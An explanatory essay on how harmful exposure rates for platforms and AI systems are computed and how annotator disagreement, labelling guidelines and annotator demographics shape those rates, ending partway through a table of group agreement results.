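# What a Measured Rate of Harmful Exposure Means When Annotators Disagree About Harm

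## What is a harmful exposure rate, and where do its labels come from?

A harmful exposure rate is the share of sampled exposures that a stated labelling procedure counts as harmful. An exposure is one occasion on which somebody could meet harmful material: one view of a post or video, one conversation with an AI system, or one response that a model produces. Social media companies publish such rates for their platforms. AI developers compute them before and after they release a model, and outside researchers compute them to check on both. The arithmetic is a single division:

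harmful exposure rate = exposures labelled harmful ÷ all sampled exposures

The numerator is the hard part to measure, because a server log records that a view took place but not whether the content was harmful. That label has to come from an annotator (a person who labels content as harmful or not) or a judge (a classifier or language model that labels content in place of a person). Annotators often disagree with one another, and judges disagree with annotators, so the rate depends on which of them supplies the labels.

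### Views, conversations and attacks

On a content platform, the harmful exposure rate is usually the share of views that go to harmful posts. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts with 100,000 views in total, and ten of the posts, or 1%, are harmful. If those ten posts get 50 views between them, the harmful exposure rate is 50 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05%. If one of them goes viral and the ten together get 5,000 of the 100,000 views, the rate is 5%, a hundred times higher, even though the share of harmful posts is still 1%.

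*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of a harmful exposure rate, which Pinterest applies to each day's views. Each item's views are multiplied by 1 if the item violates the policy and by 0 if it does not, and the sum is divided by the total number of views. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar figure for YouTube, the violative view rate.

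The rate weights content by views because content nobody sees does no harm. Facebook compares its metric to an air-quality reading, which gives the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. Meta's guide to the metric, *Prevalence* (2025), states the assumption behind this weighting, which is that the impact of violating content is proportional to the number of times people view it. Within one policy area, a view of a marginal case therefore adds as much to the rate as a view of the worst case.

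An AI developer can do much the same with conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method they tested at OpenAI. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. A language-model judge then decides whether that response shows one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast for the released model. Outsiders have no access to these conversations, but in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that a public collection from 2023 and 2024 gave rates that were, on average, within roughly a factor of three of the real ones.

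Developers also test models on prompts picked for their difficulty. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but their failure rates don't measure how often users will encounter failures, and they predict it poorly. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at categories of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next. Results on the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 92% for the simulated conversations.

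When exposures are deliberate attempts to make a system produce harmful output, the rate is usually called the attack success rate, meaning the fraction of attacks that an annotator or a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this rate depends on what counts as one attack. Huang and colleagues had earlier reported that their jailbreak (a method for getting around a model's safety training) succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an older method. The two percentages measure different things, because the older method got one response per request, while the new one got 392 and was counted as successful if the most promising of them was harmful. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries.

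### From a definition of harm to a number

Measuring a rate of harmful exposure always involves defining harm, writing a guideline that turns the definition into instructions, sampling items, labeling them, applying a rule to combine multiple labels on one item, and dividing to get the rate. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which covers six platforms in four countries, is a useful example because the choices made at each step are documented.

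The European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation defines disinformation partly by the intent to deceive or profit. A fact-checker cannot tell intent from a single post, so the project dropped that condition and counted any verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm. The written guideline, which the team revised after pilot tests, has nine labels, including mis/disinformation, "borderline" (content that feeds a misleading narrative without necessarily stating a falsehood), "abusive" and "unverifiable".

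The team searched for about 100 keywords per language and collected about 3.3 million posts. From these, it drew 500 relevant posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Half of the keywords were ambiguous terms or terms typical of misleading claims, so the measured rate applies to contested topics rather than to everything on the platform. In each country, one fact-checker labelled all the posts and a second independently labelled a random fifth of them. The two chose the same label for 85% of those posts. When they disagreed, they discussed the post and agreed on a final label, whereas many other projects take a majority vote.

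TikTok's rate was 25% when calculated as mis/disinformation posts divided by the total of mis/disinformation, credible and unverifiable posts. Adding borderline and abusive posts to both the numerator and the denominator raises the rate to 43%, with the same sample and labels. The wider definition also changes the order of the platforms. YouTube is slightly above X on the narrow definition (12% against 11%, with overlapping intervals) but clearly below it on the wide one (27% against 32%).

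A change in how reviewers label samples can have the same effect. Instagram's rate for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how the samples were labelled.

### The quantity and the estimate

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, the quantity one wants to know, from the estimate, the number a study produces. For a platform, the estimand might be the share of all views last month that were of hate speech. The estimate would then be the share of a few thousand sampled views that one team of annotators labelled as hate speech. The estimate differs from the estimand because of both chance in the sampling and the way the annotators label the views.

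Chouldechova and colleagues put the labelling part into an equation. Let α be the true rate under the criteria one actually cares about. Suppose a judge catches a fraction TPR of the harmful items (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). The rate it produces will then, on average, be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When harm is rare, wrongly flagged harmless views can outnumber correctly flagged harmful ones. Suppose 500 of 100,000 views are harmful, a true rate of 0.5%, and a judge catches 90% of harmful views (its TPR) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its FPR). It flags 450 harmful views and 995 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 1.445%, nearly three times the true one. Anyone who knows the TPR and FPR can recover the true rate with the correction from Dobi and colleagues, (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), which here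 returns 0.5%. Pinterest treats this correction as optional, preferring to keep the core metric simple and monitor the error rates over time.

The correction needs reference labels, the labels treated as correct when scoring a judge or an annotator. These also come from people, usually specialists in the policy. If the specialists would disagree on an item, α has no settled value until somebody decides whose judgement counts as correct, and under which written standard. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it isn't meaningful to talk about a judge's accuracy without precise criteria for success.

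Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the effect of loose criteria with a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Attack success rates on two OpenAI models had exceeded 80% in the set's political activities category. They read the ten prompts in that category and found one where a compliant answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly fine. Those rates may accurately reflect what the judge flagged, but they are weak evidence that the models were dangerous.

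OpenAI's forecasts call for some of the same caution. Williams and colleagues checked them against rates from real traffic after release, which most evaluations don't do. But the same kind of judge, with the same instructions, produced both numbers. A close match is therefore good evidence about the sampling and the simulation, but it doesn't show whether the judge is right about what counts as misbehaviour. The researchers acknowledge this, describing their rates as outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect.

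### How far two annotators agree

The simplest check on a set of labels is to have two people label the same items independently and count the matches. The raw percentage can mislead, since two people who labelled at random would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed proportion of matches and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

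Take 1,000 sampled views and two annotators, A and B, who each call 12 of them harmful.

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: harmful | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| A: not harmful | 10 | 978 | 988 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

They agree on 2 + 978 = 980 views, so Pₒ is 0.98. If each had assigned those 12 "harmful" labels at random, both would say "harmful" with probability 0.012 × 0.012 and both would say "not harmful" with probability 0.988 × 0.988. The sum, Pₑ, is about 0.9763. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9763) ÷ (1 − 0.9763), or about 0.16, which counts as "slight" agreement on a widely used verbal scale. If harm had been common, with 490 views in each of the two agreeing cells and the same 20 disagreements, observed agreement would still be 98%, but chance agreement would drop to 0.5 and kappa would be 0.96.

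Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990, and it is easy to find in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports on two veterinarians who examined 60 dogs and agreed on 88% of left eyes, with a kappa of 0.18. Rebalancing the table so that both verdicts were about equally common raised kappa to 0.77, with agreement unchanged. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a constructed example with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05.

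The same thing happens in AI safety data. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which tests requests for malicious code, includes a set of prompts with 98.9% agreement and a slightly negative kappa, because nearly every prompt in it has the same label. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media comments, kappa is exactly zero on some subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label, which makes observed and chance agreement identical.

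Both papers treat the low kappa as an artefact of lopsided data, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* also reports Gwet's AC₁, a coefficient that lopsided data affect much less. This approach is reasonable as a general check on labelling quality, but it is less reassuring for a harmful exposure rate, which depends entirely on the views that were flagged. In the table above, AC₁ is 0.98 even though A and B agree on only 2 of the 22 views that either of them flagged. Almost all of their agreement comes from the 978 easy cases that neither flagged.

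Reporting agreement separately for each label, as Kowalska and colleagues describe, is more informative. Agreement on "harmful" is twice the number of views both annotators flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both, which gives 4 ÷ 24, or 17%. The same calculation for "not harmful" gives 99%. A and B each arrive at a rate of 1.2%, but the rate is 0.2% if a view counts as harmful only when both flag it, and 2.2% if one flag is enough. A rate near 1% is not unusually low for a platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026.

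### What a confidence interval leaves out

A published rate often comes with a 95% confidence interval. For a simple random sample of n views and a measured rate p, the usual formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Annotator A's rate of 1.2% from 1,000 views has an interval of about 0.5% to 1.9%. This interval shows how far the rate might move if A labelled a different random sample, and it takes every label as given. With 100,000 views it would narrow to roughly 1.13% to 1.27%, but if A and B still disagreed as often, the "both" and "either" rates would remain 0.2% and 2.2%. Meta's published ranges also express sampling uncertainty, and Meta lists labelling mistakes as a separate caveat.

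Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured how much uncertainty such an interval can miss. They had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language under 12 reasonable versions of the task, which differed in, for example, whether the model saw tweets singly or in batches of six. Sampling alone gave an interval of ±1.5 percentage points. This grew to ±1.6 when they included variation between repeated runs, ±11.1 when they added the version of the task, and ±12.8 when they added the choice of model. Most setups gave consistent labels when repeated (median kappa was 0.91), so rerunning one of them would have revealed little of this variation. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose kappa across repeated runs ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the version of the task. Human labels also varied with the version of the task, but less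 than the models' labels did. Across five versions of a human labelling task on the same tweets, the standard deviation of the rate was about 3 percentage points, compared with nearly 6 for the models.

Averaging over more items reduces the error from the choice of items, but only averaging over several judges reduces the error from the choice of judge. With one judge, a larger sample just narrows the interval around that judge's answer. In simulations from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

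Science Feedback built some of the doubt about labels into its intervals. In Slovakia, for example, the first fact-checker had labeled 68 of the double-checked posts abusive, and 12 of those moved to another label after discussion. When the team recomputed the rates on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, it used the frequencies of such changes to switch labels that only one person had assigned. TikTok's interval of 22.6% to 27.5% therefore accounts for the possibility that a colleague on the same team, working from the same guideline, might persuade a fact-checker to change a label. It does not account for people who would have written the guideline differently, and the 43% rate under the wider definition lies far outside it.

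## Why do people label the same content differently?

Science Feedback's paired fact-checkers used the same written guideline but chose different labels for 15% of the posts they both checked. People disagree about labels for three broad reasons: they make mistakes, the item or the instructions are unclear, or they have different views about what is harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls these operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, and argues that each needs its own remedy. Training and quality control reduce mistakes, and clearer wording reduces ambiguity. Neither helps when people understand the task but disagree about harm, so somebody has to decide how to accommodate the different views.

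### Mistakes, unclear tasks and different values

Some mistakes are lapses of attention on scattered items, while others are misunderstandings that an annotator repeats throughout the task. For example, many safety datasets pair a user's request with an AI system's response but have only one label for the pair. Even when annotators are told to judge only the response, some may judge the whole exchange. They could then mark a refusal to explain bomb-making as unsafe because the request was unsafe.

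Careful annotators can label the same content differently when the task is ambiguous or vague, a distinction from *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. A task is ambiguous when context is missing. "You're dead tomorrow" could be a threat or a joke before a tennis match, and nobody can tell which without the rest of the conversation. A task is vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept. A ban on "offensive language", an example from Oesterling and colleagues, doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson.

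More context and better wording don't resolve a difference of values. Two annotators may agree that a joke mocks a religion, and that the policy bans harmful jokes, and still disagree about whether mocking a religion harms anyone. It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from unclear wording or differing values. Oesterling and colleagues mention a policy asking for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes this vague wording precise has to choose whose idea of equality to adopt, and some of the people who had read it differently will reject the result.

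### From a person's view to a recorded label

The label in a dataset may also not show what the annotator thought. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models the steps between an annotator's judgment and the recorded label. It starts from the observation that one person may find several answers reasonable. Asked "Is this response harmful?", a person may accept only "yes", only "no", or both. A person's stable response set is the set of answers they would consistently endorse when working carefully.

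The model then allows for error. A person asked to tick every reasonable answer may overlook one or tick one by mistake, so the observed response set can differ from the stable one. Most labelling tasks instead ask for exactly one answer, so anyone who accepts both has to pick one. This forced choice is the last step in the model.

Suppose Ana and Ben are both asked whether a chatbot's explanation of how to pick a lock breaks a policy against "help with burglary". The user may be locked out of their own home, so Ana and Ben each think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers, and neither makes an error. If each independently picks "yes" half the time, two of the four equally likely outcomes (yes–no and no–yes) are disagreements. They will therefore disagree half the time despite having identical views. Even if both pick "no" 80% of the time, they will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of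 the time.

For a whole annotator pool (the set of people from whom labels are drawn), Guerdan and colleagues write the model as a product of matrices:

recorded answers = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of people with each stable response set, E gives the chance that a person with a given stable set reports each possible observed set, and F gives the chance that a person with a given observed set picks each answer. In one of their illustrations, 30% of people find both answers reasonable and choose between them at random. Suppose another 20% accept only "yes" and the other 50% accept only "no". Without errors, 20% + 15% = 35% of the recorded answers will be "yes". Now suppose a tenth of the people who accept only "no" misread the item and report only "yes". They make up 5% of all the people, so the recorded share of "yes" rises to 40%.

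Working backwards from the recorded answers is much harder. Each of these pools records 35% "yes" if nobody makes an error and the people who accept both answers choose at random:

| Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Record "yes" | Find "yes" reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 70% |

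In the top row, people hold firm and opposing views. In the bottom row, nobody is sure that the item is harmful, but 70% think it reasonable to call it harmful. A majority vote gives "not harmful" in all three cases. A platform that wants to count every item that most people could reasonably call harmful would include the item in the bottom row and leave out the one in the top row, but it can't tell them apart from forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be worked out from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it tells people what to do when several answers seem reasonable. It would be enough to add a "maybe" option and tell people to use it in exactly that situation. The proof assumes that people make no errors.

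The model also assumes that, for a given item, everyone with the same response set has the same chance of picking "yes". Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. If cautious annotators always answer "harmful" when unsure and relaxed ones never do, their labels will look like firm disagreement even though both groups are unsure. The model doesn't distinguish unclear tasks from different values either. A person who accepts only "yes" may have a strict view of harm, or may have settled on one reading of a vague rule without noticing the other.

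The paper doesn't establish how often people find both answers reasonable. The human ratings in its datasets were forced choices, so when the researchers used the model to compare automated judges, they had to try a range of assumptions about the response sets behind those ratings.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a policy

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which asks annotators for their own view, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one fixed policy whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how people see hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing its rules needs prescriptive ones.

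Suppose 8 of 20 annotators call a post harmful, so its flag share (the fraction of annotators who call an item harmful) is 40%. With descriptive labels, this is a small opinion poll. It suggests that around 40% of the people the annotators represent would find the post harmful, although some of the 20 may have misread it, and the labels alone can't show how many. Low agreement is then a finding about the subject and only weak evidence about the quality of the annotation. With prescriptive labels, the post is supposed to have one correct label. Either some annotators misapplied the policy or the policy doesn't settle the case, and the people running the project have something to fix.

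A harmful exposure rate calculated from descriptive labels estimates how often people see content that annotators personally find harmful, while one calculated from prescriptive labels estimates how often people see content that breaks a particular policy. Meta's and YouTube's figures are of the second kind. The two rates could differ widely on the same sample of views without either being wrong.

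Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators.

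| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group were given a definition and told to apply it, yet they agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinions, and the posts that divided the two groups weren't systematically different. The control group seems to have filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. Röttger and colleagues argue that many existing datasets have this problem because their creators never decided which kind of label they wanted. Such labels are hard to interpret as either a survey of opinion or the application of a policy.

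The prescriptive group's kappa of 0.78 is good evidence that people can apply these guidelines consistently, but it is not evidence that the guidelines draw the line in the right place. Since the assignment was random, the group's members presumably started out with views about as varied as everyone else's. They set those views aside to follow the guidelines, and stricter or laxer guidelines might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

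Detailed guidelines don't remove personal judgement completely. A guide for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, but as Röttger and colleagues point out, no guideline can cover every possible post. When two annotators still disagree, it would help to know which rule each applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that datasets rarely include this, and proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each item's label. If one annotator had applied a ban on slurs and the other an exemption for quotations, the policy would need a rule about which takes priority. If both had applied the ban and reached different answers, either they disagreed about what counts as a slur or one of them made a mistake.

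### Same words, different labels

Researchers often have to infer why annotators disagreed from labels that somebody else collected. HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, provides unusually good evidence for this. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used these highlights in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* to test whether careless reading explains the disagreements.

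The researchers concentrated on posts that nobody called normal but that split the annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive". These made up 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%) in the dataset's test portion. They reasoned that if some annotators had misread the posts, annotators who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. They measured overlap as the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. If one person highlights four words and the other highlights three of those four, the overlap is 0.75.

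The average overlap in highlighted words was 0.586 for pairs of annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.770). Among pairs with different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

This is fair evidence against one kind of mistake, in which an annotator skims the post and misses the offending part. It's much weaker evidence for the "minority values" in the paper's title. Annotators who read carefully but had only a vague idea of where "offensive" ends and "hate speech" begins would produce the same pattern, and so would someone who understood the post but clicked the wrong label. In a short post with one obvious slur, almost everyone may highlight the slur whatever label they choose. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that a two-to-one split could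 still be one person's misreading. They also can't distinguish cultural differences from personal ones, because they had only three annotators per post and no information about who those annotators were.

These disputes affect some harmful exposure rates but not others. If a rate counts both hate speech and offensive posts as harmful, all 405 posts have a flag share of 100%. If it counts only hate speech, each has a flag share of one third or two thirds.

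### Changing the question

If some items are inherently hard to judge, people should disagree about the same items however the question is put. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 conversations, each with two possible AI responses. Half the conversations came from a collection about helpfulness and half from one about harmlessness. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, labelled their share in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses side by side, chose the better one, and said whether it was a little or much better. Two people labelled each item.

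Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But people tended to disagree about different items in each. The correlation between the size of the disagreement on an item in one format and in the other was only 0.2. The most disputed items made up about a tenth of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between these two sets was 0.25, where identical sets would score 1 and random disputes would give a little over 0.1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

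That conclusion may be too strong. With two annotators per item, one careless answer can create or hide a dispute. Each annotator also did each format only once, so it's unclear how well the disputed items would have matched if the annotators had repeated the same format a month later. They rated "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined, and their training examples covered helpfulness and made-up facts as well as harm. A task with a detailed harm policy might produce more stable disputes. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat the items disputed in one labelling project as inherently controversial.

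### Written reasons and inferred rules

Letting people explain their labels is a more direct way to find out why they chose them. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images made from prompts designed to get unsafe output. Annotators rated how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, ticked reasons such as "violent" or "stereotype", and could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, on about 17% of the ratings.

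Many comments suggest that annotators found the task unclear or misunderstood it, and 168 involve confusion about the image or the prompt. Although the instructions put the image first, some annotators also judged the prompt. One wrote that "the image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is". Others treated poor image quality as harm, and one read a distorted face as a sign of pain. Context can also split opinion. For an image made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", annotators ticked "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" four times, and several commented that people would mistake the paint for blood unless they had read the description.

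The usual question, "Is this harmful?", also leaves out who might be harmed. On a scale from 0 to 4, every gender and ethnic group in the study rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves, with average differences of 0.14 to 0.39 points. If the task had only asked the usual question, two people with the same opinion of an image could have given different answers because one was thinking of themselves and the other of a child who might see it.

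Annotators can also agree that content is harmful but disagree about why. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, annotators ticked "sexual" 19 times, "stereotype" 18 times and "not harmful" only four times. If they had been asked just whether the image was harmful, their answers would have shown broad agreement but not their different objections.

The comments are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how common they are. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 (14%) wrote more than 20 each and together produced over a third of all the comments. The stated reasons may also be wrong, since Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may make up a plausible reason afterwards.

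For this reason, they infer each annotator's implicit policy from the labels alone. They use a language model's text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to mark which of 483 safety-relevant concepts, such as ammunition, are present in each text. They then fit a simple model for each annotator that predicts which texts that person will call unsafe. One version produces readable rules. Ana's rule might be "unsafe if the text mentions drugs", and Ben's "unsafe if it mentions drugs and gives instructions". The concepts only cover what is in a text, and everyone's model uses the same markings, so differences between the models should come from how people weigh the content.

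These inferred policies were right more than 80% of the time on labels from language models acting as annotators. They also predicted how the labels would change when the researchers edited a text, and recovered differences that the researchers had planted. Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to human safety ratings of chatbot conversations. It found places where annotators seemed to have misread the instructions, and differences between demographic groups. The accuracy figure may not hold for people, who may be less consistent than language models.

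A rule can accurately describe how an annotator labels content without explaining why. Ana may flag every mention of drugs because she thinks the policy bans the topic, or because she thinks the topic is harmful. A rule can also reflect a consistent mistake, such as always judging the request instead of the response. Random slips fit no rule, so they end up among the labels that the model fails to predict, along with labels that depend on anything the 483 concepts leave out. We could learn more about Ana by asking her both whether a text breaks the policy and whether she personally finds it harmful. Röttger and colleagues gave these two questions to separate groups.

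## How much do harm labels depend on who the annotators are?

Oesterling and colleagues inferred annotators' policies from their labels and found differences between demographic groups. If groups label differently on average, two annotator pools can produce different harmful exposure rates from the same sample of views. Whoever recruits a pool can therefore affect the rate, on purpose or by accident, through how many of the annotators are women, over 50 or from India.

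Most studies find that demographic groups differ on average in how they label harm, but that the gaps are modest and vary with the content. People within a group also disagree a great deal, so an annotator's age, gender or ethnicity poorly predicts how they will label a particular item.

### Group differences change with the content

Much of the early evidence comes from social media. Kumar and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate the toxicity of posts from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. According to a summary in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), LGBTQ+ annotators were more likely than others to call a post toxic. People who often saw toxic attacks on others were less likely to call a post toxic.

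Sap and colleagues (2022) looked separately at anti-Black posts, vulgar posts and posts in African American English. They had 641 people rate 15 posts, and another 173 people rate about 600. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?* that more conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts as less toxic than other annotators did, but the posts in African American English as more toxic. In a sample with both kinds of post, these differences could cancel out. Conservative and liberal annotators would then arrive at the same rate while disagreeing about which posts are harmful.

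A project can't assume that recruiting more members of a targeted group will raise the measured rate, because studies have found opposite results. Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that some groups, including LGBTQ people, were most sensitive to attacks on their own group, according to Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. But *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. The paper calls this "amplified harm" and suggests that outsiders overestimate the harm because Americans have become more sensitive about these groups. That explanation assumes the members' labels are correct, but the ratings show only that the two sides disagree. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different content and different annotators.

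### Separating a group from its strictest members

Most labelling projects have only three to five annotators per item, which is too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a collection of chatbot conversations with far more annotators per item in *DICES Dataset*. For the part called DICES-350, they had 123 people in the United States label the same 350 conversations. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 annotators included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (Latino or Latina), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people.

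Annotators answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last response, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, the researchers counted that annotator's overall label as "unsafe". About 33% of the 36,400 overall labels were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

Homan and colleagues give an example of how far groups can differ. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Nine of the 25 White annotators (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black annotators (70%). Whether a majority vote labelled the conversation unsafe would therefore depend on which of these two groups annotated it.

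The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap, which is plausible. But they picked this conversation as an illustration from among 350. If both groups had been equally likely to flag it, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 2% of the time, so a few gaps of this size among 350 conversations could easily be due to chance.

To look for more general patterns, Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with a larger set of conversations that people in the United States and India had labelled. This gave them 252 annotators, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 labels. They couldn't treat the labels as independent evidence, because each annotator labelled many conversations. Suppose Ana is strict and flags most of the 350 conversations she sees. In a simple comparison by gender, her labels could make women look strict even if she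 is the only woman who is.

A multilevel model deals with this by giving each annotator and each conversation a separate baseline. In simplified form, it looks like this:

tendency to answer "unsafe" = overall level + this annotator's strictness + this conversation's riskiness + effects of ethnicity, gender, age and education

The model now treats Ana's labels mainly as evidence about Ana. Its estimate for a group depends on how many people in the group are strict, so the thousands of labels from 23 Black annotators count as evidence from 23 people rather than as independent labels.

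Homan and colleagues then let the effect of ethnicity vary with gender, age and education. Researchers call this an intersectional analysis, and it can reveal differences that cancel out in broader categories. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of people in each cell:

| Share of items flagged | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 30% | 20% |
| Group B | 30% | 40% |
| Both groups | 30% | 30% |

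Men and women differ by ten points in each group, but in opposite directions, so comparing their overall averages shows no difference. The real data had a similar pattern. Women reported more safety problems than men among White and South Asian annotators, but fewer among East Asian annotators.

In the researchers' simpler model, which leaves out combinations of factors, South Asian annotators had about three times the odds of White annotators of giving a more severe label (odds ratio 3.08, 95% interval 2.17 to 4.39), and East Asian annotators had about half the odds (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.77). The researchers conclude that ethnicity matters in combination with other factors but has no clear effect alone. That last claim is doubtful, because in the model with combinations, the coefficient for an ethnic group describes roughly the men with a college degree in the first round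 of labelling, not the whole group. Neither model includes the annotator's country, so part of the South Asian result may be a difference between India and the United States.

Dividing annotators into narrower groups also leaves fewer people in each. In one of the paper's most striking results, Indigenous annotators with a high school education or less were about three times as likely as White annotators to report content as unsafe. But the study had only ten Indigenous annotators of any education level, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

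### Agreement within and between groups

A group of annotators can have a distinctive view of harm without being stricter than other groups. Suppose two groups label the same 100 posts. Everyone within a group flags the same 10 posts, but the two groups have no flagged posts in common. Both groups produce a rate of 10%, yet they disagree about every post that either flags.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, look for such patterns by comparing two kinds of agreement:

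group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as they agree with one another. A higher index suggests a shared perspective, while an index below 1 means members agree more with outsiders. The researchers measure agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of annotators. They measure agreement between groups with a similar statistic that pairs each member with outsiders.

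They then check whether chance could explain an index. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, leave all the labels as they are, and calculate the index again. Repeating this many times shows how often random groups produce an index as extreme as the real one. Each annotator's labels stay together, so one strict person's labels aren't counted as independent pieces of evidence.

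These are some of the results for DICES-350:

| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
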